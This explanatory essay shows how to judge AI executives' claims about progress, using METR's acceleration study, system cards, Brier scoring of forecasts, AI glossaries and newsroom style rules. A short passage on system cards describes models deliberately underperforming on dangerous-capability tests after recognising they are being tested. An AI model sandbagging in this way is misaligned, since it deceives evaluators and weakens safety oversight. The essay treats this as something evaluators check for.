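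AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* makes the same distinction. It criticizes tests with easily checked answers for encouraging speculation that recursive self-improvement is close. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

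Ordinary office work falls in between. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them by the standards applied to people. The best models scored 65% on average. Someone still has to find and fix the other third, so that score doesn't make a model worth two thirds of an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of benchmark scores, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee.

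A company's claims about coding, hacking or mathematics deserve less suspicion than its claims about research judgment, at least until someone finds a good way to train and test judgment.

### "Two or three times more productive"

In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman reported hearing from scientists that AI had made them two or three times more productive. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterward they believed it had made them about 20% faster.

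A second trial, with AI tools from late 2025, gave a more favorable result. METR (2026) estimated in February that programmers who returned from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, with a range from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers needed 4% less time, with a range from 15% less to 9% more. Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

Converting these time savings into output per hour makes them comparable with Altman's figures. Someone who needs 18% less time gets about 1.2 times as much done per hour (1 ÷ 0.82). Even the most favorable end of the range, 38% less time, gives only about 1.6 times as much. Doubling productivity would require cutting the time by 50%, and tripling it would require cutting the time by 67%.

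METR warns that its estimates are probably too low. Programmers who gain the most from AI may stay out of the trial, or withhold the tasks where AI helps most, because they refuse to do half their tasks without it. METR calls these effects severe and is redesigning the study. The trials also studied programmers, whereas Altman was quoting scientists, and the tools have improved a lot since. The trials show that feeling much faster is weak evidence of being much faster, but they can't show that Altman's scientists were wrong.

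Researchers can also measure output directly. Epoch AI examined the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced more than 24 hours' worth of work. No one could do that unaided, so AI clearly helped. But those days are exceptions, AI models made the estimates, and some of the code may be work nobody would have bothered to do by hand.

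A large speedup on one task also produces a smaller gain across the whole job. The Decoder reports that Google finished a complex code migration six times as fast as it could have a year earlier. Suppose a scientist spends 40% of the week on coding and AI makes coding six times as fast. The week's work then takes 60% + 40% ÷ 6, or about 67%, of the original time, so the scientist is 1.5 times as productive. Even if coding took no time at all, the scientist's output would not double.

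Altman's figure of 0.34 watt-hours per query has held up better. Epoch AI had estimated about 0.3 watt-hours for a typical ChatGPT query in February 2025. That August, Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours, or 0.10 if it counted only the active AI chips and excluded idle machines, other hardware and cooling. Altman's figure is therefore plausible for a short exchange with a chatbot in 2025, but it is a poor guide to the energy used by an agent that works for hours. At the same rate, an agent that called the model a thousand times would use 340 watt-hours, roughly a third of what a modern refrigerator uses in a day.

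### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement for its share offering, contains a more precise claim about AI research than any of Altman's three remarks. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold of "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". To meet that threshold under its safety policy, Anthropic must observe or expect its AI's capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also be plausibly due to AI doing research rather than to more computing power or other resources.

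In the S-1, the phrase "dramatically accelerated progress" refers to a published definition with a number in it, though in an interview it would be puffery. Most of the other risk factors are less useful to a reader who wants to know about the present. For example, a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" describes what might happen one day and could appear in any AI company's filing, while the sentence about Anthropic's own threshold is specific to Anthropic.

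The word "may" also matters because American companies can get into trouble for describing something as a possibility after it has already happened. In 2021, a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue a lawsuit against Alphabet, which had referred them to its general warnings about security failures without disclosing one it had already found. Readers could therefore ask whether Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

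METR investigated this inside Anthropic and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. Its central estimate is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Mowshowitz gives the range as about 1.3 to 3 times and adds that METR thinks AI research by AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concludes from it that Anthropic has already met its threshold.

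She may be right, but the estimate doesn't settle it. The central figure is exactly at the threshold, and the range extends well below it. If the pace doubled and AI caused 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to only 1.6 times the old rate, and it's unclear whether Anthropic's definition would count that. Given METR's estimate, "may imminently meet" looks cautious but not false.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the removals and listed what was missing, so readers know where the gaps are. But they still have to trust METR's judgment about evidence they cannot see, and METR's researchers were very unsure how to interpret much of it.

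Anthropic's pace could have doubled even though Google found no significant acceleration, since the two labs may use AI differently and they measured progress in different ways. The doubling is also compatible with the failures in Epoch's test, because AI that can't invent a training method by itself can still help people who can, by running their experiments sooner and fixing their code.

METR's estimate is the strongest public evidence that AI is substantially speeding up AI research somewhere, and it makes Altman's claim that "the takeoff has started" more plausible than it was in 2025. Cotra writes in a subtitle that superintelligence could follow within a year "if acceleration compounds". Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. But one doubling isn't enough to show whether the speedup compounds, which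 would take repeated measurements.

### How to read a system card

Most capability claims will never appear in a share offering, so the best document available is usually the system card, if the company publishes one. In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would publish such reports for major new models, covering safety tests and significant limitations. Fortune (2025) reported that Google later released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one.

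A reader should first find out who ran each test. xAI states in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) that the model's biology abilities "significantly exceed human expert baselines", but that, according to outside testers, its hacking abilities remain below those of a human professional. Outside testers have less reason to make a model look good, though they often get less time with it. Google's Argon report has a separate section on outside testing for each main type of misuse, so readers can easily see where Google relied only on its own tests.

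The help a model gets during a test, which testers call elicitation, matters just as much. It includes the tools the model can use, how long it may work and how many attempts it gets. Epoch's review of Mythos Preview lists how different organizations score hacking tests. The number of attempts alone can greatly change a result. The last column of the following table shows the score of an imaginary model with a 10% chance of solving each task on any one attempt.

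| Test | Who runs it | How it is scored | Score of the imaginary model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking puzzles | UK government | Average success on a single attempt | 10% |
| SCONE-Bench | Anthropic | At least one success in 8 attempts | 57% |
| OpenAI's hacking puzzles | OpenAI | At least one success in 12 attempts | 72% |
| OpenAI's simulated networks | OpenAI | At least one success in 16 attempts | 81% |

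Both ways of scoring are honest. Attackers can try sixteen times, so the higher figure is a fair guide to the danger. The 10% figure is more useful to someone who wants to give the model a task and leave it unsupervised.

Test results also depend on the safeguards in place. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card that it tests the model without the additional safeguards used in the finished product. The results may therefore look worse than what users will experience, and a reporter would be wrong to quote them as the behavior of ChatGPT.

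Finally, a score's meaning depends on its baseline, the result it is compared with. A gain over the company's previous model shows progress but doesn't show how the model compares with people or with a rival's product. Scores for older models can also change. OpenAI notes that its figures for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch, so readers should compare models within one card rather than across two.

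The highest achievable score on a test can be well below 100%. In ExploitGym, one of the tests in Epoch's review, models try to exploit 898 real software flaws, but its creators estimate that only 60% to 70% of them can be exploited in the required way. Epoch therefore treats 65% as full marks. A model that scored 50% would have solved about three quarters of what was possible, so a headline saying it "failed half the test" would understate its ability.

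A model may also score low because it deliberately underperformed. Google's Argon report has a section on whether the model recognized that it was being tested and did worse on purpose. If a model card reports low scores on dangerous abilities without discussing this possibility, readers can't rule it out.

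## Scoring predictions against what happened

Tests can show what an AI system does now, but a forecast can't be scored until its date arrives. Even then, many forecasts can't be scored because the forecaster left something out. A complete forecast has an event, a date, a probability and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. Few public statements about AI have all four. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a paper on a large forecasting project, opens by stating that public debates about AI "rarely culminate in precise, falsifiable forecasts".

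The rule for deciding whether a prediction came true causes the most trouble. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) contrasts two predictions. Ray Kurzweil predicted that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, a known test in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. Another researcher predicted an "Omega point" in 2040, and a scorer would have to study his paper to learn what counts as one.

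### The Brier score

Weather forecasters have used the Brier score since the 1950s. The formula is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who knows nothing about the events can score 0.25 by always answering 50%, so a forecaster with a higher average has done worse than that.

With this formula, forecasters get their best (lowest) expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q and states p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Only the first term depends on p, and it is smallest when p equals q.

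Executives usually give a word instead of a number, and the score then depends on how the scorer reads the word.

| Reading of "likely" | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

A forecaster who wrote "likely" can decide afterward what probability the word meant. They can claim 0.9 if the event happens, for a penalty of 0.01, and 0.6 if it doesn't, for a penalty of 0.36. If such events happen three times out of four, this forecaster's penalty averages 0.10, while someone who stated 75% every time averages 0.19. The vague word cuts the penalty roughly in half without any extra knowledge. "May" protects a forecaster even better, because it fits any probability above zero.

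### Altman's "novel insights"

In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), Altman wrote that 2026 "will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". Mathematics is the best place to test this prediction, because a computer can check a proof and experts know which problems are open.

On September 8, 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by one of the company's internal systems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and for about 90 years nobody had known whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down. The proof shows that it can develop a mathematical singularity in finite time. The problem is one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, and people had solved only one of the others. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes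 Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI ran its model on all six open problems, with up to 10,000 agents working at once for about 88 hours. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted four questions to ask of any such proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day: the formal statement correctly expresses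 the hypothesis, the code compiles, it proves that statement, and several independent checking programs accept the proof.

A strict scorer might ask whether the insights came from the AI. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided Claude for months, though he credits it with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The Navier–Stokes proof also has a disputed history. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI said its researchers and agents had not seen the pair's unpublished work, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

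Other results from the same year are harder to credit to a human guide. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, and Torres notes that most came from a single prompt. A scorer could also require an insight that people can understand, and the Riemann proof would fail that test for now because written versions run to more than 250,000 pages. But Altman predicted systems that could find new insights and did not promise that they would explain them. His forecast was correct and scores between 0.01 and 0.16, depending on how one reads "likely".

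Altman deserves somewhat less credit for the forecast than an outsider would. He runs a lab that was trying to build such systems, and he could see its unreleased models, so he was partly describing his own plans. Being right about 2026 also doesn't support the essay's opening line about the event horizon.

His other forecast, that robots able to do real-world tasks "may" arrive in 2027, is still open. Taken literally, it was already true when he wrote it, because robots have welded cars for decades. Someone who wants to score it should choose a test now. For example, the test might require a robot on public sale to clear a table and load a dishwasher in at least nine of ten homes it has never seen.

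### Amodei on code, Musk on AGI

Dario Amodei made his best-known forecast on March 10, 2025, as transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He thought AI would be writing 90% of "the code" within three to six months and might be writing "essentially all" of it in twelve months, so the deadlines were September 2025 and March 2026. He did not say whose code he meant, but "the code" sounds like programming in general.

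Amodei was wrong about Google, where AI wrote about half of new code in the fall of 2025 and just over 75% a year later. The most favorable case is Anthropic, which reported a share of more than 80% in June 2026, nine months after the first deadline. The share was probably still below 90%, since a company that had reached that figure would have published it. Still, Anthropic's share had been in the low single digits in January 2025. Amodei got the date wrong, but he was right about the direction and closer than anyone who expected AI to remain a minor aid to programmers.

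In the same conversation, he made a forecast that is easier to score. He was "70 or 80 percent" confident that within two, three or "maybe four" years, models would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields and able to do any remote work. Scorers will still have to decide how to compare a model with a Nobel laureate. At 75% confidence, he will score 0.06 if such models exist by March 2029 and 0.56 if they don't.

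Amodei later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He may be right, but people tend to remember their old predictions as better than they were. A year or two is also a large error for a forecast of three to six months.

Elon Musk's predictions of AGI have done worse. Marcus lists AGI by 2025 among Musk's failed promises. In April 2024, Musk said that AI smarter than the smartest person would probably arrive the next year, or within two years. No system met that description by April 2026, the later deadline. But in 2022 he had said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and that forecast is still open. Scoring only one of these two statements would misrepresent his record.

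### Vinge and Kurzweil

Vernor Vinge's 1993 paper predicted that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He was right that it would not arrive before 2005, and his prediction that it will arrive by 2030 has four years left to come true. I. J. Good expected it before 2000 and was wrong.

Kurzweil's 2005 book contains enough dated claims to show where his method works.

| Kurzweil's prediction | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
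|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer matches the brain's computing power, which he put at 10¹⁶ calculations per second | 2010 | Nearly right; Japan's K computer reached that speed in November 2011 |
| $1,000 buys the same computing power | Around 2020 | Wrong; $1,000 bought less than a hundredth of it on an ordinary graphics card |
| Brain scans lead to an effective model of human intelligence | Mid-2020s | Wrong |
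| A computer passes the Turing test | 2029 | Open; models have fooled most judges in short chats, but a bet he made on the question requires long interviews |
| The Singularity | 2045 | Open |

He did best on supercomputers, where he could extend a steady trend, and badly on brain science, which needed discoveries. Armstrong and Sotala call these two kinds of progress "grind" and "insight", and argue that people can forecast grind fairly well but can hardly forecast insight at all. Their example of an insight whose timing nobody could predict was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They took the problem's age as a hint that a proof was not close, and 14 years later there was still none.

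Kurzweil may yet be right that human-level AI will arrive by 2029. But he expected engineers to build it by copying the brain, and the language models of 2026 came from training on text. If the prediction comes true, a scorer should still count it as correct, but readers should consider his mistake about the method when deciding how far to trust his date of 2045.

### Forecasts by skeptics

Skeptics' predictions need scoring too, though they less often come with dates. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus among its five case studies. Dreyfus argued in 1965 that AI research would soon stall, and in the 1970s much of it did. He also mocked the chess programs of his day and lost a game to one in 1967.

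Recent skeptical predictions about AI in mathematics have done badly. In June 2025, the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute said we were "very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published its proof 15 months later.

The remark appears in *Wave 2* (2025), a report from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which collects forecasts from several hundred specialists. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, the panel asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of these problems. The median answers were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters and the public gave similar answers. Experts with low estimates often argued that language models could not do this kind of work without an entirely new design.

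Some of the low estimates reflected the Clay Institute's rule of waiting at least two years after publication before awarding a prize. Several panelists thought this made the early dates nearly impossible to meet, whatever AI could do. An expert who reasoned this way could have expected the proof and still answered 10%.

Optimists on the panel often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his team was within "a year or year and a half" of solving one of the problems. It turned out to be Navier–Stokes, which a rival lab solved about two months after his deadline. A strict scorer would mark his prediction as a miss, although it was far more informative than the experts' 10%.

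The following table scores four forecasts about AI and mathematics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes the 2022 tournament that produced the first two. The last comes from users of the forecasting website Metaculus, on the question *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?*, and covers solutions by people as well as AI.

| Who forecast | Event | Probability given | Brier score |
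|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reaches gold level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Domain experts, 2022 | The same | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | AI solves or substantially helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027 | 10% | 0.81 |
| Metaculus users, by early 2025 | Anyone solves another Millennium Prize Problem before 2028 | 58% | 0.18 |

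The last two scores count the 2026 proofs as settling the questions, but a stricter rule could change the result. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) requires the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's months of guidance would probably disqualify the Riemann proof, even if a journal published it. The question's 17 forecasters gave a median answer of December 2035.

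### Studies of many predictions at once

Individual cases can't show whether people in general are good at predicting AI, so Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. The dates often differed by 50 years or more, and the most common choice was 15 to 25 years ahead. Of the 62 predictions labeled as expert, 34% gave a date 16 to 25 years away, compared with 39% of the other 33. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern.

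A popular joke is that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. A test of 55 forecasters found little support for this, since only 12 chose a date within five years of their own expected death.

The paper's most quoted conclusion, that experts predict no differently from anyone else, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that Armstrong and Sotala misread a column of their spreadsheet. It recorded how each person had arrived at a date, but they thought it recorded whether that person was an expert. As a result, Kurzweil and Good appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

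When Armstrong sorted the predictions again by who had made them, 54% of researchers working on AGI had chosen a date 10 to 25 years away, compared with 47% of futurists, 27% of other AI researchers and 13% of everyone else. The data are sparse, but after the correction, at least the people most excited about AI still tended to place it about a generation away.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, raises the possibility that experts still have the habit of placing AI about 20 years ahead. The 2023 survey's date for AI that can do every task, 2047, was 24 years away, which is within the old range. But the 2016 survey's date, 2061, was 45 years away. If experts were following the habit, the distance would have stayed about the same. It fell by almost half, which looks more like a response to evidence, though two surveys with different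 participants aren't enough to be sure.

Tournaments give better evidence because everyone answers the same precise questions. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in 2022 with 169 superforecasters and domain experts, and 38 of its 172 questions now have answers. Four of these were about AI scores on tests of reading, general knowledge and mathematics, including the Mathematical Olympiad. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters did worse than the experts despite having the best general forecasting records.

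The same forecasters overestimated green technology, so they were not simply cautious about technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They expected machines to capture 0.6 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, 60 times the actual amount.

Across all the resolved questions, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it did not clearly beat extending the trend. A reporter who hears an executive make a bold forecast can therefore start with the trend and ask why the executive expects it to change.

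People's accuracy on these short-term questions had no clear relationship with their beliefs about the risk of human extinction by 2100. Altman's success in predicting 2026 is therefore only weak evidence that he is right about superintelligence, and the skeptics' wrong predictions about mathematics don't show that they are wrong about catastrophe.

The expert panel of 2025 and 2026 collects new forecasts from 339 experts every month, to produce more forecasts that can be scored. For 2030, the median expert expects AI to use 7% of US electricity, assist in 18% of work hours and provide daily companionship to 15% of adults. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the panel's first round, which shows how the same people change their minds.

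Even a careful project can misreport a forecast. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct one headline result. The question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge events, but the first report treated their answers as the probability of the events themselves.

### Who chooses which predictions count

Most people know the failed predictions about AI better than the successful ones, because a confident claim that proves wrong makes a good story and a correct forecast soon looks obvious. Musk's date for AGI is famous, but few people quote Altman's correct prediction about novel insights.

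MIRI, the research institute that Yudkowsky founded, points out that people who thought AI was near were more likely to publish predictions, so databases of public statements lean toward early dates. Surveys reduce this problem by asking people who would otherwise have kept quiet. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Their median date for an even chance of human-level AI was between 2040 and 2050, roughly 30 years away and later than the typical public prediction. Surveys also have a selection problem, because enthusiasts are more likely to attend AI conferences and answer questionnaires.

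The score also depends on which predictions the scorekeeper chooses to count. Marcus compiled a list of Musk's failures, which he says is incomplete, but he did not set out to list Musk's successes. A company's publicist would do the opposite. The difficulty of the predictions matters as much as how many came true. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that a perfect record on whether the sun will rise tomorrow is unimpressive, so the only fair comparison is between forecasters who answered the same questions.

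To score executives' predictions more fairly, scorers would choose a set of essays and interviews and extract every dated forecast before looking up any results. Readers who don't know who the speaker is would assign a probability to each "likely" and "may". The scorers would then compare the executive's average score with the score from extending the trend. *The Gentle Singularity* would contribute two forecasts due before 2030. One has come true and the other is still open, so there is far too little evidence to judge whether Altman is a good forecaster.

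## Translating a statement for the public

Few people have time to compare a chief executive's remark with a system card, or want to wait years to learn whether it was true, so most depend on a glossary writer, a reporter, a critic or, increasingly, an AI assistant to explain it. Whoever explains a term like "AGI" has to choose among its meanings, and often doesn't tell readers that it has others.

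### Glossaries

American outlets published at least six guides to AI vocabulary between late August and mid-October 2026. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, opened *An Opinionated Glossary of AI* (2026) with "Jargon stinks" and gave a blunt verdict on each of about 30 terms. Zeteo's *AGI, ASI, RSI?* (2026) covers nine terms from the debate about whether AI could kill everyone. Jim VandeHei of Axios wrote *AI 101* (2026) as a conversation with a confused reader. On October 19, CBS News published *As AI dominates conversations, here are key terms to know*, and public radio's Here & Now published *A plain-English guide to AI jargon* (2026).

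Glossary writers disagree most about AGI. Axios' *All the AI terms you need to know* (2023) called it a "still-unachieved goal". CNET's *ChatGPT glossary* and *AGI? GPUs? Learn the definitions of the most common AI terms* add requirements that most researchers leave out. The technology site TechCrunch also has a glossary, available in Ukrainian through Сизов (2026), *З'явився глосарій штучного інтелекту*. The table below applies the five definitions to Greg Brockman's remark at the GPT-6 Astra launch, "Welcome to the AGI era".

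| Glossary | What AGI can do | What Brockman's remark would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Axios, 2023 | Reason and learn in broad ways | The model can learn about almost anything |
| CNET | Do tasks much better than people and improve itself | The model improves itself |
| *AGI? GPUs?* | Complex mental tasks, "such as displaying self-awareness" | The model is aware of itself |
| Zeteo | Match or beat people across different areas | The model is as capable as a person |
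| TechCrunch | Beat the average person at many tasks, perhaps most | The model outdoes most people at much of what they do |

Brockman claimed nothing about self-improvement or self-awareness in his remark, but someone who had looked up "AGI" in the wrong guide would think he had. Specialists distinguish AGI from self-improving AI. *What are the differences between AGI, transformative AI*, a comparison on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses "seed AI" for a system good enough at AI programming to set off recursive self-improvement. CNET combines the two ideas without mentioning the distinction.

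TechCrunch has the best explanation of artificial general intelligence (AGI) for the public. It calls the term vague, says that experts are confused too, and gives three definitions: Sam Altman's, which compares AGI to a typical person a company could hire; the one in OpenAI's charter; and Google DeepMind's, which is AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

The guides also disagree about agents. VandeHei writes that if you give an agent specific instructions, "it gets to work, as a person would." According to *AGI? GPUs?*, agentic AI "does not need a human prompt to take action". For example, in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the agent was working on a task that people had given it, but someone who had read only the second definition might assume that it started by itself.

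A glossary writer can also present one side of a dispute as fact. Zeteo warns that many of its terms have no agreed definition, and contrasts Altman, who expected OpenAI to reach AGI by the end of 2026, with Dario Amodei, who has called AGI a "marketing term". But the same entry states that chatbots can only generate text similar to what they trained on. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had published its Navier–Stokes proof. One could call even a new proof "similar" because it consists of familiar kinds of steps, but a definition that broad hardly limits what AI can do.

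After explaining that nobody fully understands what happens inside these models, VandeHei takes care to add, "This is not a disputed point." But he doesn't label the points that people do dispute. Asked whether the models think like humans, he answers "NO", although he has just defined AI as computers doing things like "reasoning". Quanta Magazine's *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean* (2025) lists "reasoning" among the "more contested terms".

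A few words are enough to show that a claim is disputed. AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* defines an intelligence explosion as a "hypothesized event" in which an AI quickly goes from modest to superhuman ability, "usually imagined" to result from recursive self-improvement. The first phrase shows that the explosion may never happen, and the second that it could have another cause.

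Glossary writers sometimes add to the jargon too. In *The colorful and cranky language of the AI era* (2026), Etzioni and Daniel Weld define more than 35 phrases, including "P(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. They also invent several, such as "promptatory" and "agentsomnia".

A reporter who uses "AGI" has to explain it in the story, even if a perfect glossary exists. The glossary is usually on a different page, and the jargon experiments suggest that optional definitions do little to make a text feel easier.

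### Newsroom rules

Many American newsrooms follow the Associated Press Stylebook, which has covered AI since 2023. Its first ten AI entries came with advice to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics and to remember that the people who build it have their own biases and aims, according to Meir's announcement, *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. In PR Daily's *Grammar Girl lays out new AP style rules*, the language writer Mignon Fogarty advises against writing, for example, that a chatbot is "actually excited to help you".

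Hofstra University's style guide, in its entry on *AI*, bases this rule on the claim that AI systems "do not have thoughts or feelings". Many researchers would agree, but not all, and Anthropic treats the moral status of its own model as an open question. The rule holds either way, because a reporter can accurately write that a chatbot produced the words "I'm excited to help" whether or not it feels anything.

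In May 2026, the AP added an entry on "AI agent" in which it tells journalists to explain what the technology is doing in the case they are covering (Chris Roush, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, 2026). This advice would also work for terms executives use. A reporter who wrote "takeoff" would then have to explain what was speeding up and by how much, and would often find that the speaker hadn't given those details.

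Style rules can be biased. Racket News' *Don't Let Activists or Robots Choose Your Words* complains that the 2026 stylebook is nearly 500 pages long, ten times the length of the 1951 edition, and discourages ordinary words like "typical" for questionable reasons. The complaint is mainly about politics, but a newsroom would also be taking a side if it banned "superintelligence" as hype or used the word for all AI, as the federal government now does. Requiring writers to explain a term is fairer than banning it, because speakers on every side can keep their words.

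The AP's rules mostly concern how to describe AI systems. In 2022, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism that deals more directly with claims. It covers misleading comparisons with people, exaggerated or untestable claims, reliance on sources who have something to gain, and failure to mention limitations. A less obvious pitfall is attributing a system's limitations to "skeptics", which makes a fact about the product sound like an opinion.

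All eighteen items on the list make AI seem more impressive than it is. By 2026, reporters also needed to avoid understating AI's abilities, since forecasters and skeptics had both underestimated recent progress. A newer list should warn against citing an old model's failure as if it applied to current models.

### Annotating a text line by line

An annotator quotes a text passage by passage and comments on each one. Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* does this with Altman's essay. Readers see Altman's words before the criticism, so they can check whether it is fair.

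The method is good for spotting small words that affect what a claim means. Altman writes that "most of us are pretty used to" digital intelligence. Mowshowitz asks who "us" is, and thinks the statement is clearly false if it means everyone on Earth. Altman also writes that the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways, because people will still love their families and swim in lakes. Mowshowitz replies that people did these things in 1000 BCE, so Altman is promising little more than that people will be alive.

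Mowshowitz also questions the essay's opening, where Altman presents it as surprising that the world isn't weirder when superintelligence is so close. He answers that a technology makes the world look weird only once it is built. If a takeoff has started, he writes, the present normality may only be the "calm before the storm".

Annotation has drawbacks. Mowshowitz accepts for the sake of argument that the takeoff has started, so a reader learns what would follow from the claim but not whether it is true. He also says at the start, without giving evidence there, that the default outcome is "very clearly" for things not to be fine, which is as contested as anything in Altman's essay. Annotations tend to be longer than the original, and most news readers need a sentence or two.

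### Seven steps

A reporter can combine these methods into a procedure that works for any statement about AI progress:

1. Quote the exact words, with the date and the place where they appeared.
2. Sort each part of the statement by kind: present fact, capability claim, forecast or metaphor.
3. Ask which definition the speaker means, and list the candidates if nobody can find out.
4. Restate each part as something that a person could observe.
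5. Say what evidence exists and who produced it.
6. State what the speaker stands to gain or lose.
7. Say what remains unknown.

The first two sentences of Altman's June 2025 essay are a good test. He writes "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started", then that "Humanity is close to building digital superintelligence" and that so far it is "much less weird than it seems like it should be". The table applies the second, third and fourth steps to each of the four claims in these sentences.

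| Words | Kind | Likely definition | What someone could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "past the event horizon" | Metaphor, phrased as a present fact | Nobody can now stop or reverse AI development | A serious attempt to stop it fails |
| "the takeoff has started" | Metaphor, phrased as a present fact | AI progress now feeds on itself | Each doubling of capability takes less time than the last |
| "close to building digital superintelligence" | Forecast without a date | AI will soon far exceed the best people in nearly every intellectual task | Such a system exists by a stated year |
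| "much less weird" | Personal impression | Life has changed less than people would have expected | Daily habits match older ones more closely than earlier predictions did |

The impression about weirdness is hard to prove wrong because it compares the present with an expectation that nobody wrote down. It doesn't fit any of the usual kinds of statement.

"Superintelligence" needs the most care at the third step. *Language and My Frustration Continue in Our RSI*, a post on LessWrong, points out that someone going by the word alone could apply it to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, because it far exceeds people at that one job. In that sense, superintelligence existed years before the essay. Altman described it as still to come, so he must have meant something broader.

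He didn't say in the essay how soon "close" was, but in September 2024 he had written that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days". Two thousand days from then is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032. A reporter can offer those years as a reasonable interpretation if the story makes clear that the timeframe comes from another essay and that he had only called it possible.

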